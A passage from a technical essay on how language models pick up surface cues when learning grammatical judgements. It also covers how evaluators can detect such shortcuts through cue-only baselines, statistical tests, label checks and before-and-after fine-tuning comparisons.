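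Once a model has learned such a cue, further training does little to teach it the rule. Under cross-entropy loss, each sentence's gradient is scaled by the probability the model assigns to the wrong label. When the log-odds favor the correct label by 5, that probability is 0.7%.

Pairing sentences removes some cues. "Amy poured water into the glass" and "\*Amy poured the glass with water" both mention a liquid, so the presence of a liquid can't help a model prefer one over the other. That cue can help in labelled classification, where the model scores sentences one at a time, if liquids are more common in the bad sentences. Even in pairs, a cue that combines the noun with the frame, such as "a liquid follows *with*", differs between the two sentences and can still lower the loss.

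Reinforcement learning can also teach the surface cue, even though the model may produce a conflict item itself. A listener would react to that item as a speaker of English, but a reward model that has learned the cue would score it by the cue, and training would reinforce the mistake.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this for DPO in a simplified model. It divides a response's features into core features, which determine which response is better, and spurious features, which don't. The quantity inside σ is then a weighted sum of the differences between the two responses in both kinds of feature. Spurious features can lower the loss because they predict the preferred response on average, or because they correlate with core features. Both relationships depend on where the pairs come from, so collecting more pairs from the same source does not solve the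 problem.

Their remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in the spurious feature. For the locative, a tie might be "spray the wall with water" and "spray the wall with sand". In one test, they trained a small Llama model on pairs in which the safe response always won and usually contained more emojis, then tested it on pairs with the emoji pattern reversed. The model picked the safe response in 59.3% of the reversed pairs when 500 randomly chosen ties were added to its training. That rose to 68.4% with the 500 ties on which the original DPO model had shown the strongest preferences, so the model still picked the unsafe response in nearly a third of the pairs.

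Trainers can also introduce cues by accident. *Selective Tie Learning* planted its emojis deliberately, but *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines preference data in which every response comes from one of the same two models. The preferred and rejected responses then differ in the two models' habits as well as in quality. Reward accuracy, the share of pairs on which the model in training favours the preferred response, differed by about 27% between this set-up and one with a larger pool of models. A gap this large suggests an extra signal, though it does not show which habit supplied it.

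### A worked example with two features

A small example shows how much a classifier can rely on a cue even when the rule is available. Each with-frame sentence has a rule feature, which is +1 if the verb allows the frame and −1 if it doesn't, and a cue feature, which is +3 if the noun after "with" is a solid and −3 if it is a liquid. In a training set of matching items, both features always have the same sign as the correct label.

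A linear classifier adds the features up with weights, *s* = *w*<sub>r</sub>*r* + *w*<sub>c</sub>*c*. To get every training item right with a margin of at least 1, it needs

$$w_r + 3w_c \geq 1$$

The weights (1, 0) meet this condition using only the rule, and (0, 1/3) meet it using only the cue. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. If a straight boundary can separate the data, then given unlimited time, the weights settle on the direction of the solution with the smallest norm, √(*w*<sub>r</sub>² + *w*<sub>c</sub>²). Here that solution is (0.1, 0.3), which gives the cue three times the weight of the rule. Its norm is 0.32, compared with 1 for the rule alone.

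This classifier gives every acceptable matching item a score of 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1 and every unacceptable one a score of −1, so it makes no errors on them. "Fill the glass with water" is an acceptable conflict item with features +1 and −3. Its score is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the classifier wrongly rejects it.

Conflict items in the training set add a second condition, *w*<sub>r</sub> − 3*w*<sub>c</sub> ≥ 1. Adding the two conditions gives *w*<sub>r</sub> ≥ 1, so the smallest solution is now (1, 0), which gives the cue zero weight.

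The result also depends on the cue's size. If the cue feature is ±*B* instead of ±3, the classifier trained only on matching items scores (1 − *B*²)/(1 + *B*²) on the conflict item, so it gets the item right if *B* is below 1 and wrong if *B* is above 1. In a real network, *B* corresponds loosely to how prominently the model represents the cue compared with the rule. Researchers can measure how easily a model can extract each feature.

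### Why one conflict item is rarely enough

In theory, a single conflict item is enough to move the weights to (1, 0). Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, explain why training usually stops before the weights get there. At the start, all items contribute equally to the update. If a share *p* of them are matching, the first step moves the rule's weight and the cue's weight in the ratio 1 to (2*p* − 1)*B*. With 99 matching items, one conflict item and *B* = 3, the ratio is 1 to 2.94, so the classifier starts out following the cue.

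The classifier eventually gets the conflict items right, because their loss grows while the other losses shrink. The example has an exact solution for very small steps and the exponential loss e<sup>−*ys*</sup>, which behaves much like cross-entropy. Training time here is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate (the size of each step). If 10% of the items are conflict items, the classifier begins to get them right at time 3.3. If the share is 1%, it does so at time 44, and at 0.1%, at time 480. In the 1% case, the average training loss has by then fallen from 1 to about 0.02, and many people would have stopped training earlier.

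The cue's weight also does not return to zero. In the 1% case, it levels off at about 0.77, while the rule's weight keeps growing, but only logarithmically with time. Nagarajan and colleagues prove more generally that the cue's contribution shrinks relative to the rule's at this logarithmic rate, and that it shrinks more slowly when the cue matches the labels more closely.

They also tested the effect in neural networks. They made two copies of a set of images, adding a cue that agreed with the labels in one copy and disagreed with them in the other, and then repeated the agreeing copy until it outnumbered the other ten to one. Networks trained on this set relied more on the cue than networks trained on equal numbers of each copy, although both sets contained the same distinct images.

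Real fine-tuning is also short and noisy. Three passes over CoLA's 8,551 training sentences in batches of 32 make about 800 updates, and each sentence contributes to only three of them. A lone conflict item might also be mislabeled. Many trainers add a penalty on large weights, and the total loss can then be lower if the model still gets the item wrong.

The two-feature example also makes the rule too easy to learn, because one feature already encodes whether a verb allows a frame. A learner that must work this out verb by verb can treat conflict items as exceptions. Suppose a training set has 100 verbs with one sentence each, 90 matching and 10 conflict. The classifier has a separate feature of size 1 for each verb and a cue feature of ±1. In the smallest-norm solution, the weight is 0.79 for the cue, and its size is 0.21 for each matching verb and 1.79 for each conflict verb. This solution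 classifies all 100 sentences correctly. But a new verb has no learned weight, so the classifier relies only on the cue and gets every conflict item with a new verb wrong.

Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The smallest-norm classifier still uses the cue when fitting a few exceptions takes much smaller weights than fitting the whole set without the cue. Real networks represent related verbs in similar ways, so they could learn the rule in a way that the 100-verb classifier can't. Still, the example suggests that conflict items need to be varied as well as numerous. Inoculation experiments add a small share of conflict items to the training data to measure how many a real model needs.

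### Explicit negative examples for agreement

Noji and Takamura's study used LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sentence one word at a time, so it is now mainly of historical interest. But it is directly about grammar, and the researchers controlled the negative feedback. They trained the networks on 80 million words of Wikipedia and made negative examples by changing the grammatical number of present-tense verbs ("is" to "are") and reflexive pronouns ("himself" to "themselves"). They then tested the networks on minimal pairs built from templates. The table gives the percentage accuracy, averaged over five training runs.

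| Test sentences | No negative examples | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, simple | 98.1 | 100.0 |
| Agreement across a prepositional phrase | 92.6 | 98.6 |
| Agreement across a subject relative | 91.5 | 99.8 |
| Agreement across an object relative | 84.5 | 93.7 |
| Reflexive, simple | 94.1 | 99.9 |
| Reflexive in an embedded clause | 80.8 | 97.9 |
| Reflexive across an object relative | 74.9 | 73.9 |

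"The authors that like the chef laugh" contains a subject relative, and "The authors that the chef likes laugh" contains an object relative. Comparing the good word with the bad one seems to have helped. An alternative loss that only lowers the bad word's probability reached 88.7% on agreement across object relatives, and worked only with a very large weight.

Object relatives are rarer in text, so Noji and Takamura added sentences until the training data had about eight times as many. On test sentences with the same vocabulary as the subject relatives, the best average rose to 97.1%, still short of 99.8%. They conclude that the difficulty with object relatives came from the architecture itself.

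Scores on reflexives across object relatives did not improve, despite large gains elsewhere. One possible explanation is that the network learned a surface cue from the negative examples, which was to match the pronoun to the nearest noun. This would improve scores on simple and embedded reflexives, such as "The pilots said the chef hurt himself", but not on sentences like "The chef that the pilots like hurt himself", where the nearest noun is the wrong one. The network can't have relied on this cue alone for reflexives, or it would have failed every item in which the two nouns differ in number. Splitting the scores by whether the nouns match in number would test this explanation.

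Verb agreement did improve across object relatives, and the training data may explain why it differed from reflexive pronouns. Wikipedia has many present-tense verbs, and some follow a misleading noun, as in "park with several companies is". Those sentences are conflict items for the nearest-noun cue. Reflexive pronouns are much rarer, so the training data presumably contained few conflict items for them.

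To check whether the networks had only learned which words to penalise, Noji and Takamura removed the negative examples for the 13 verbs in the test. Accuracy fell little on most constructions, but on long coordinations such as "The senators like to watch television shows and are..." it fell from 99.0% to 90.8%. Most of that loss came from sentences where the verb to be judged was "like" or where "likes" came earlier. Accuracy on "like" fell from 94.0% to 51.0%, with large differences between runs, while accuracy on the other verbs fell from 99.6% to 95.2%. Noji and Takamura suspect the cause is that "like" is usually a preposition. Removing the negative examples for a whole construction had similar effects, except that it hurt object relatives more. The networks had therefore learned something more general than a list of bad words, but it did not apply equally well to every verb or construction.

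### Caregiver reactions as a reward

Parents seldom correct a child's grammar, but they do say "What?" when they fail to understand. Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, used such reactions as rewards for small language models. They first trained the models on up to 10 million words of adults talking to children. Separate reward models then learned, from recorded conversations, to predict how a caregiver would respond to a child's utterance. The researchers compared four kinds of response:

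- communicative feedback, meaning either an acknowledgement such as "okay" or a request for clarification such as "huh?";
- structural alignment, the reuse of the child's sentence structure;
- semantic contingency, a reply close in meaning to what the child said;
- affective feedback, such as warmth or approval.

None of these rewards reliably improved accuracy on BLiMP or on Zorro, a similar set of minimal pairs with vocabulary suited to children. They did change how often the models' own sentences were grammatical, as judged by an automatic classifier and adjusted for sentence length and invented words. In models first trained on 1 million words, structural alignment raised the chance that a sentence was grammatical by 7.7 percentage points, and clarification requests raised it by 5.0. Semantic contingency lowered it by 9.2 points and affective feedback by 3.8. The effects in the 10-million-word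 models went in the same directions but were smaller.

Liu and colleagues suggest that semantic contingency backfired because caregivers often repair a child's error while keeping its meaning. A child who says "he a lion" may hear "yes, he is a lion", which counts as a close match. The reward model could then learn to score ungrammatical sentences highly.

The structural alignment reward succeeded, but it has a similar weakness. It measures overlap in pairs of neighbouring parts of speech, such as a pronoun followed by a verb. The printed samples from the model trained on this reward include "you are a good boy", which the classifier accepted, and "we are a good boy", which it rejected. Both have the same sequence of parts of speech, so the measure can't distinguish them. A model could earn the reward by repeating a few common sentence patterns, and its output would become more grammatical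 on average without the model learning anything new about agreement. A few samples can't establish that this happened, but it would be consistent with the flat scores on minimal pairs.

The minimal pairs may also fail to detect an improvement. Fourtassi points out in *Learning Grammar from Caregiver Feedback* that at least 40% of young children's errors leave out a required word, as in "need some milk", and that the minimal pairs in BLiMP and Zorro do not target such errors. Reinforcement learning changes what a model tends to produce, so an improvement might show up only in tests of the errors it used to make. Liu and colleagues accept that their results don't settle this, and propose building tests around errors that children and models produce.

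They also trained an idealised reward model directly on grammaticality, and this one improved both the models' own sentences and their benchmark scores. However, the reward model had learned from the BLiMP and Zorro sentences themselves, so the higher scores show that this kind of training can change a model's judgements, but not that the models would do better on an out-of-distribution test.

### Evidence from outside grammar

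Two other studies concern only the training method, since neither tests grammar. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models of three sizes on arithmetic problems, questions about a document, and writing instructions. They planted a spurious pattern in either 10% or 90% of the training examples. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers only, with DPO and with KTO, a related method that learns from single answers marked good or bad.

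The outcome depended on the task. When correct arithmetic solutions always contained words such as "the" or "number", raising the share of spurious examples from 10% to 90% barely changed accuracy, which went from 55.1% to 56.7% for supervised fine-tuning and from 77.5% to 78.1% for DPO. When the spurious pattern was to answer document questions with "no answer", supervised fine-tuning fell from 46.5% to 10.8%, KTO from 30.7% to 20.0%, and DPO only from 30.9% to 28.4%. A model can therefore pick up a damaging shortcut from good examples alone, which weakens any suggestion from the locative study that negative labels are especially to blame.

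The stable scores are harder to interpret. A solution that includes the word "the" can still be correct, so a model could adopt the habit without losing accuracy. A test in which following the cue led to a wrong answer would have been more informative. DPO's apparent robustness may also partly reflect lighter training. It scored between 30% and 31% on all four document tasks at the 10% level, which suggests that it may have barely changed the models. It ran for one pass over the data with a low learning rate, while supervised fine-tuning ran for three passes with a rate nearly seven times as high.

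Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, argue for negative feedback. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on correct answers to multiple-choice questions and another on wrong answers. Their combined system, Likra, subtracts each answer's log-probability under the second copy from its log-probability under the first, then picks the answer with the highest result. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 60.0% before fine-tuning, 66.3% after fine-tuning on correct answers, and 81.2% as part of Likra. Increasing the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 percentage points, whereas doubling the number of correct answers added less than one. Replacing the copy trained on correct answers with the original model made little difference.

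Hamdan and Yuret reason that a hundred or so wrong answers can't teach a model much science, so the model must already have had the knowledge. That seems plausible, as does the CoLA team's similar claim about their labels, but the wrong answers might also teach the model what wrong answers look like. People who write multiple-choice tests have habits that can show in their wrong answers, and in HellaSwag, the other benchmark in the study, a language model wrote the wrong endings. Likra raised Mistral's score on that benchmark from 83.2% to 96.3%.

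Training on wrong answers unrelated to the question, such as HellaSwag endings attached to science questions, still brought Likra to about 70% on ARC, and such text could hardly have taught the model the style of ARC's wrong options. More plausible wrong answers helped more. Both explanations predict this result, because plausible wrong options to the same question teach the model more about the subject and also most closely resemble the wrong options in the test. Giving the two copies the answer options without the questions would help to separate the two explanations, because any accuracy above chance would then have to come from the options alone.

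## Listing the surface cues and scoring each one alone

A cue-only baseline is the score a simple classifier reaches when it can see only a surface cue. One example would be giving the copies of Likra the answer options without the questions. These baselines take little compute, and an evaluator should run them before any other check. If a cue predicts the labels no better than chance, it can't explain a high score by itself. Cues that predict the labels well need further testing.

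### Writing down the rule and the cues

The evaluator first writes the target rule so that it gives every test sentence a label. For the locative alternation, this is a list of verbs with the frames each one allows and the source of the list. *A Theory of Language Learning* (2021) cites Levin and Rappaport's count of 152 locative verbs, only some of which take both frames, so a test with 20 verbs covers a small sample.

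A yes/no label for each verb may also be too coarse. *Investigating representations of verb bias in neural language models* (2020) describes human ratings of 200 dative verbs in sentences like "give her the book". Linguists had sorted the verbs into those that allow this frame and those that don't, but the ratings formed a continuum. If locative verbs behave the same way, the label on a borderline verb is partly arbitrary, and a model that disagrees with it may match speakers' judgments at least as well as a model that agrees.

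Next, the evaluator lists the properties that could stand in for the rule, with a baseline for each.

| Cue | How it could match the labels | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Verb identity | Some verbs occur mostly in bad sentences | Most common label for each verb |
| Preposition | "With" occurs more often in bad sentences | Most common label for each preposition |
| Noun type | The noun after "with" is usually a liquid in bad sentences | Most common label for each noun type in each slot |
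| Sentence length | Bad sentences are longer | Cut-off on the number of words |
| Word frequency | Bad sentences contain rarer words | Cut-off on average word frequency |
| Word-pair frequency | Bad sentences contain unusual word sequences | N-gram model |
| Position | Good sentences tend to end with a container | Most common label for the word in a fixed position |
| Template or generator | One template produced most of the bad sentences | Bag of words, or most common label for each template |

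A bag-of-words classifier uses the words in a sentence but not their order. An n-gram model estimates the probability of each word from the *n* − 1 words before it, so a 5-gram model uses the previous four. The evaluator should train baselines that need labels on the same training set as the fine-tuned model, and score them on the same test sentences with the same metric.

Each baseline also needs a separate score on every subset where the model is scored. In Veres and Sampson's locative test, each one-frame verb appears in both frames, so predicting each verb's most common label is no better than guessing on these verbs. The preposition is much more informative. Among the into-only verbs, every sentence with "with" is unacceptable and every other sentence is acceptable. A classifier that rejects "with" and accepts everything else would therefore have an MCC of 1 on these verbs and −1 on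 the with-only verbs.

A model could score high on one group just because it is biased against one preposition. ELECTRA-large's scores of 0.62 and 0.74 can't both have come from such a bias, because it would raise one score and lower the other. Every verb in the test with solids is into-only, so a high score there could come from this bias alone.

### Reading the gap between baseline and model

Suppose a single-cue baseline gets 75 of 100 sentences right and the model gets 90. The model could follow the cue on those 75 and get 15 of the other 25 right another way. Its score on the 25 is more useful than the 15-point gap, because they are conflict items already in the test set. If there are only a few, the evaluator will have to write more, as a later section describes.

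A baseline that scores below chance can help rule out a surface cue. *Detecting and Exorcising Statistical Demons from Language Models* (Wick, Silverstein and colleagues, 2020) discusses an example from Chomsky, "\*John and Mary is in the room". A model that relies on word pairs would prefer this to the correct sentence with "are", because "Mary is" and "is in" are more common than "Mary are" and "are in". A model that reliably prefers "are" in such sentences can't be relying on those pairs alone.

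Neural models seem to learn this kind of statistic. Wick and colleagues fitted a trigram model to newspaper text, had it generate sentences, and measured how well neural models predicted those sentences. Prediction improved with model size, training time and training data. That isn't conclusive, since trigram text is mostly normal English over short stretches and any better model of English should predict it better. But when they trained LSTMs to assign lower probability to trigram text, errors on the hardest subject-verb agreement sentences fell by up to 46%. Negative feedback can therefore weaken a model's reliance on a surface cue if the negative examples contain the cue without the grammar.

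### Published baselines on BLiMP and CoLA

For BLiMP, Warstadt and colleagues built a 5-gram model from 3.1 billion words. The table compares its percentage accuracy with that of GPT-2 and of individual people.

| Phenomenon | 5-gram | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of BLiMP | 61.2 | 81.5 | 88.6 |
| Reflexive pronoun agreement | 47.9 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 60.3 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
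| Argument structure | 71.9 | 78.3 | 90.0 |
| Irregular forms | 79.5 | 84.1 | 97.0 |

Warstadt and colleagues conclude that local word statistics alone probably can't solve BLiMP. That seems right for the benchmark as a whole, but it is less clear for argument structure, the category closest to the locative alternation. In that category, the 5-gram model scored only 6.4 points below GPT-2 and 2.4 points above Transformer-XL, a neural model trained on about a thirtieth as much text as the 5-gram model.

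A 5-gram model also misses simple cues that span more than five words. In BLiMP's subject-verb agreement sentences, the subject is always the first noun, even when another noun comes between it and the verb, so a rule that matches the verb to the first noun gives the right answer without analyzing the sentence's structure. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* applies hand-written rules to every set in BLiMP and Zorro. Always choosing the sentence whose third-last word is "the" solves one set in Zorro, and choosing the sentence that contains "more" or "fewer" solves another. The rules averaged 84.35% on BLiMP and 93.97% on Zorro, with perfect scores on 14 of BLiMP's 67 sets and 14 of Zorro's 23.

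The researchers wrote these rules after seeing the sentences, so the scores show which shortcuts are possible, not which ones a model uses. Training on ordinary text alone doesn't reward a model for favouring "the" in third-last position, but training on labelled sentences from the same templates does. The idealised reward model in Liu and colleagues' caregiver study was trained on BLiMP and Zorro sentences, so it could have picked up rules like these.

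An n-gram baseline is most informative when it is trained on the same text as the neural model. In one such comparison on Zorro, BabyBERTa, a small model trained on speech to children, averaged 78.9%, a 5-gram model averaged 63.4%, and a 5-gram model that used only parts of speech averaged 57.6%. Yet at least one of the 5-gram models beat BabyBERTa on 11 of the 23 sets.

*BLiMP-RO* (Popa, Feroiu and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar comparison for Romanian. It reduced the effect of length and word frequency by subtracting the log-probability of a sentence's individual words from that of the whole sentence and dividing by the number of tokens. After training on the same million words, a trigram model scored 62% and a small GPT-2 scored 65% on 508 test items, with overlapping confidence intervals. On a further 5,942 pairs, they scored 59% and 68%, so the small gap on the first set was partly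 due to sample size.

For CoLA, Warstadt and colleagues trained a classifier on the sum of each sentence's word embeddings, which discards word order. Its MCC was 0.063 on the main test set, while their best neural model reached 0.341. A trigram model with a cut-off chosen on CoLA's labels reached 0.142. Individual words therefore explain little of the best model's overall score. But CoLA mixes many constructions, so a cue that works only for locatives would barely affect the total. Testing for such a cue would require running the same baselines on locative sentences alone.

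### Testing single features

A cue might be a particular word that nobody thought to list. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a statistical test that can check every word in a dataset. They assume that in a language-understanding task no single feature should predict the label by itself. If a word occurs *n* times and a share *p̂* of those occurrences have a given label, the test compares *p̂* with the share *p*<sub>0</sub> expected if the word carried no information:

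$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

If half of 200 with-frame training sentences are unacceptable, *p*<sub>0</sub> is 0.5. If "water" occurs in 40 of the 200, and 30 of those 40 are unacceptable, *p̂* is 0.75 and *z* is 0.25/0.079, or about 3.2. That passes a one-sided test at the 1% level, which requires 2.33, but an evaluator who tests 500 words will find some high values by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 1% by the number of tests, which raises the threshold to about 4.1, so "water" no longer passes.

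Now suppose a liquid of any kind follows "with" in 100 of the sentences, and 75 of those are unacceptable. The proportion is the same, but *z* is now 5.0, which passes easily. The evaluator finds the cue only by grouping the nouns, so the word-by-word test does not replace the list of cues. (In a dataset like CoLA, where 29.5% of sentences are unacceptable, *p*<sub>0</sub> for that label should be 0.295.)

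Small datasets severely limit the test. With *p*<sub>0</sub> at 0.5, a word that always has the same label has a *z* equal to the square root of *n*, so it needs 17 occurrences to pass the threshold of 4.1. Words less strongly linked to a label need many more. Gardner and colleagues model biased data collection as a writer who discards a fraction *r* of the drafts in which a feature appears with one of the labels. The other label's share then rises from one half to 1/(2 − *r*). A writer who discards half of such drafts raises it to two thirds, which takes about 152 occurrences to detect.

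Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, a dataset for training models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Many ordinary words passed, including "for", "to" and "near". They then fed single words to a model trained on SNLI. For each of the three labels, they compared the 50 words most strongly linked to it with the 50 least linked. The model's average probability for the label was 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher for the strongly linked words. They acknowledge that single-word inputs are unnatural, but the difference suggests that models learn even weak links.

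Their assumption needs adjusting for verb frames. In a locative dataset, "pour" combined with "with" should predict the label perfectly, because that is the rule. Gardner and colleagues found a similar case when they tested how well verb-preposition pairs predict whether a phrase belongs with the verb or the noun. "Have" plus "of" almost determined the answer, and they accepted this as a fact of English. The evaluator therefore has to decide in advance which features should be predictive under the rule.

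### Unlisted cues and combinations

Some cues predict the label only in combination. In a balanced set, "liquid" and "with" might each be equally common in good and bad sentences, while sentences with a liquid after "with" are nearly always bad. Testing every pair of 500 words would take 124,750 tests. With that many tests, a pair that always had the same label would need to occur about 28 times to be statistically significant, and few pairs occur that often in a set of a few hundred sentences.

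A broader baseline hides the part of the sentence that the rule depends on. If that part is the verb, the evaluator replaces every verb with a blank, so "Amy poured water into the glass" becomes "Amy ___ water into the glass", and fine-tunes the same network on the blanked sentences. If the network still scores above chance on blanked test sentences, something other than the verb predicts the labels, even if it wasn't on the list of cues. The evaluator can then balance the set by adding grammatical sentences such as "fill the glass with water", which is identical to "\*pour the glass with water" once the verb is blanked.

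A chance-level score is weaker evidence, since the network may have had too few examples to learn a complicated combination. Blanking the verb also can't reveal cues in the verb itself. A model could reject the with-frame for rare verbs, or for verbs that usually go with liquids, and the blank would hide these cues along with the information the rule uses.

### Finding test sentences in the training data

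A fine-tuned model can also succeed by remembering training sentences, as it could with the one locative pair that Veres and Sampson's test shares with CoLA. To look for such overlap, an evaluator can take four steps:

1. Put both datasets in lower case, remove punctuation, reduce verbs to their base forms and search for exact matches.
2. Replace names and nouns with placeholders and search again. "Tom drips the floor with paint" and "Ann dripped the table with oil" both become "NAME drip the NOUN with NOUN", which makes them near-copies.
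3. Count how often each test verb occurs in each frame in the training data, and with which labels.
4. Score the model separately on exact matches, near-copies, other sentences whose verb and frame occur together in training, and everything else.

A memory baseline, which gives each test sentence the label of the most similar training sentence, is also useful here, but its similarity measure has to take the frame into account. CoLA splits examples with optional words into separate entries, so "Betsy buttered the toast" and "\*Betsy buttered at the toast" differ by one word and have opposite labels. A measure that only counts shared words could easily copy the label from the wrong sentence.

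Searching for exact matches is not enough for verb frames. CoLA's training set includes sentences from the reference work on English verb classes, and over 40% of its development sentences involve some change in a verb's usual arguments. *Verb Argument Structure Alternations in Word and Sentence Embeddings* reports that adding CoLA to the training data improved judgements on a combined set of verb alternations, and attributes this to CoLA's broad coverage. Shared verbs and frames could have produced the same improvement, and the counts from step 3 would help to distinguish between these explanations.

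### Checking the labels

All of these scores depend on the labels being right. Linguistics students judged a sample of CoLA, and their majority verdict contradicted 13% of the published labels. Warstadt and colleagues attribute one or two percentage points of this to errors in extracting text from PDFs, and the rest to missing context or differences in dialect. A model that always agreed with the students' majority would score 87% on that sample, and a model that had learned a quirk of the labels could score higher.

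The number of judges matters because speakers disagree. If 80% of speakers prefer the intended sentence of a pair, a single judge will pick it 80% of the time, the majority of three judges 90%, and the majority of five 94%. BLiMP had 20 judges per pair, but for only five pairs from each of its 67 sets, about 0.5% of the benchmark. Popa and colleagues had at least 50 people judge every item in their hand-written Romanian set. The majority chose the intended sentence in 487 of the 488 items that contrasted a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one.

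Language models seem like a cheap replacement for these judges. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) tested three models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna) on 348 BLiMP pairs and 1,693 Quebec French pairs with individual human judgements. They looked particularly at disputed pairs, where at most half the judges chose the intended sentence. These made up 5.5% of the BLiMP pairs and 6.6% of the French ones.

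When asked to choose the more natural sentence in each BLiMP pair, the models agreed with the human majority 93.7% to 95.3% of the time, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they detected only 9% to 20% of the disputed pairs, while a single person detected 47%. Most labels are right, so a validator that approved every label would still agree with people on about 94.5% of these pairs. Asking the models to rate each sentence separately raised detection to between 38% and 52%, but also produced many more false alarms. When Tang and Qu weighed missed pairs against false alarms, they found no model that outperformed a single human judge on either dataset. Their planned comparison with a panel of three people was inconclusive because only 19 BLiMP pairs were disputed.

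The models' false alarms also tended to fall on pairs that other models got wrong. Tang and Qu tested ten smaller open models on the pairs that people supported. Accuracy was 18.9 percentage points lower on the pairs that Gemini had flagged as doubtful than on those it had accepted. Flagged pairs had lower accuracy in all 70 combinations of tested model and validation method. Removing every pair that Gemini flagged raised the tested models' accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number at random made no difference. The ranking of the ten models hardly changed.

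Pairs that a single person flagged were also 13.7 points harder for the models, so some of the gap reflects general difficulty. In a repeat with Dutch sentences, the gap for Gemini's flags was 13.4 points, but the evidence that model flags marked harder pairs than human flags did was much weaker.

One French pair shows how this kind of filtering could hide a shortcut. It contrasts "copinages" with the English loanword "plugs" in otherwise identical sentences. Of the human judges, 92% chose "copinages", but six of the seven validation methods flagged the pair, and only two of the ten tested models preferred the intended sentence. Tang and Qu suspect that rare words explain some of these cases, though they didn't test this. If they are right, a language model used as a filter would tend to delete pairs in which word frequency favors the wrong sentence, and a model that relied on frequency would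 then score higher.

Tang and Qu recommend sending flagged pairs to people instead of deleting them, and using several judges for each pair. In their data, three people found disputed pairs more reliably than any of the models did, after allowing for false alarms. With three judges per pair, a locative test of 300 pairs would need 900 judgements, which would cost $45 at BLiMP's rate of 25 cents for five.

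## Measuring what the model knew before fine-tuning

Even using a test with sound labels and no easy cues, we can't tell whether a fine-tuned model learned a contrast from the fine-tuning labels or already knew it. A shortcut is more likely if the model failed on the same sentences before fine-tuning. Veres and Sampson report their classifiers' locative scores only after fine-tuning, so ELECTRA-large could have learned the contrast from the labels or known it already.

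### Comparing the same items before and after

A useful comparison uses the same model, test sentences and scoring method before and after fine-tuning. It also includes the results for each pair, because the total score can hide a change in how the model chooses between sentences. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 minimal pairs right before fine-tuning and 90 right afterwards. It may have gained 10 pairs and lost none, or gained 18 and lost 8. If most of the 8 lost pairs contain conflict items such as "fill the glass with water", fine-tuning has probably taught the model the cue, even though its score rose.

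This comparison is harder to make for classifiers like those trained on CoLA. Fine-tuning usually replaces the layer that predicts words with a new layer that outputs "acceptable" or "unacceptable". The new layer starts with random weights, so its answers before training don't reflect what the model knew. Evaluators commonly measure that earlier knowledge in one of three other ways.

| Measurement | What the model provides | What else affects the score |
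|---|---|---|
| Minimal-pair probability | A probability for each sentence | Meaning, word choice, how common each frame is |
| Yes/no prompting | An answer about one sentence | Understanding of the question, its wording, a bias towards one answer |
| Classifier on frozen representations | Its internal numbers for one sentence | What the classifier learns from the labels |

The frozen classifier is the closest match to ordinary fine-tuning. The evaluator first trains only the new output layer, then repeats the training with the whole network free to change. Both versions judge single sentences, learn from the same labels and receive an MCC, so the difference between their scores shows what changing the rest of the network added. But the frozen version also receives direct negative evidence, and its output layer can pick up the liquid cue. Running it on a network of the same design with random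 weights helps to show how much it can learn from the labels without pretraining.

Minimal-pair probabilities need no labels. They also suit models fine-tuned with a margin loss or DPO, because these models still predict words after training. The evaluator can therefore use the same measurement before and after fine-tuning.

### Asking a model or reading its probabilities

Asking a model whether a sentence is acceptable seems the most direct method, since linguists ask people the same question. *Systematic testing of three Language Models* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023) reports that models prompted this way had low accuracy, changed their answers when a question was repeated, and were biased towards "yes". The GPT-3 model that called nearly every locative grammatical fits that bias.

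Hu, Mahowald and co-authors (2024) replied in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*. They instead compared the probabilities of the two sentences in each minimal pair, and found that the models largely agreed with people. In their 2025 paper on string probability, Hu and colleagues explain why the two methods can give different results. To answer "Is this sentence grammatical?", a model must know what "grammatical" means and be able to answer questions truthfully. They imagine a model trained on text that never contains the word "grammatical". It would know as much about sentence structure as any other model but couldn't answer the question.

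A bias towards "yes" can also hide a distinction the model makes. Suppose it gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 after every acceptable sentence and 0.7 after every unacceptable one. Its most likely answer is always "yes", so it scores 50% on a balanced test. Yet ranking the sentences by the probability of "yes" would separate them perfectly. Using that probability also removes the randomness of sampled answers, although the result can still depend on how the question is worded.

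Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected that the reply had held models and people to different standards, since people had judged each sentence without its partner. Hu and colleagues answer that a test should suit its subject, and that nobody would judge a squirrel's intelligence by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube. That is fair, but it gives researchers some freedom to pick the test on which a model looks best.

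Part of the disagreement goes away if researchers process the data from people and models in the same way. People can rate each sentence on its own, and the researcher can subtract the average rating of the bad sentence from that of the good one. The same subtraction works for a model's log-probabilities. Hu and colleagues did this with existing ratings of English and Chinese sentences, and the rating differences correlated with the models' log-probability differences.

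The models that Dentella and her co-authors prompted are also old. When asked to choose between two sentences, Tang and Qu's 2026 models usually chose the same one as most people. Prompting may be the only option for a commercial model that returns text without sentence probabilities. But an evaluator looking for a shortcut is comparing two states of one model, so using the same method for both matters more than making a fair comparison with people. If the evaluator used a yes/no prompt before fine-tuning and a trained classifier afterwards, much of the apparent gain could come from the change of method.

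### What a difference in probability shows

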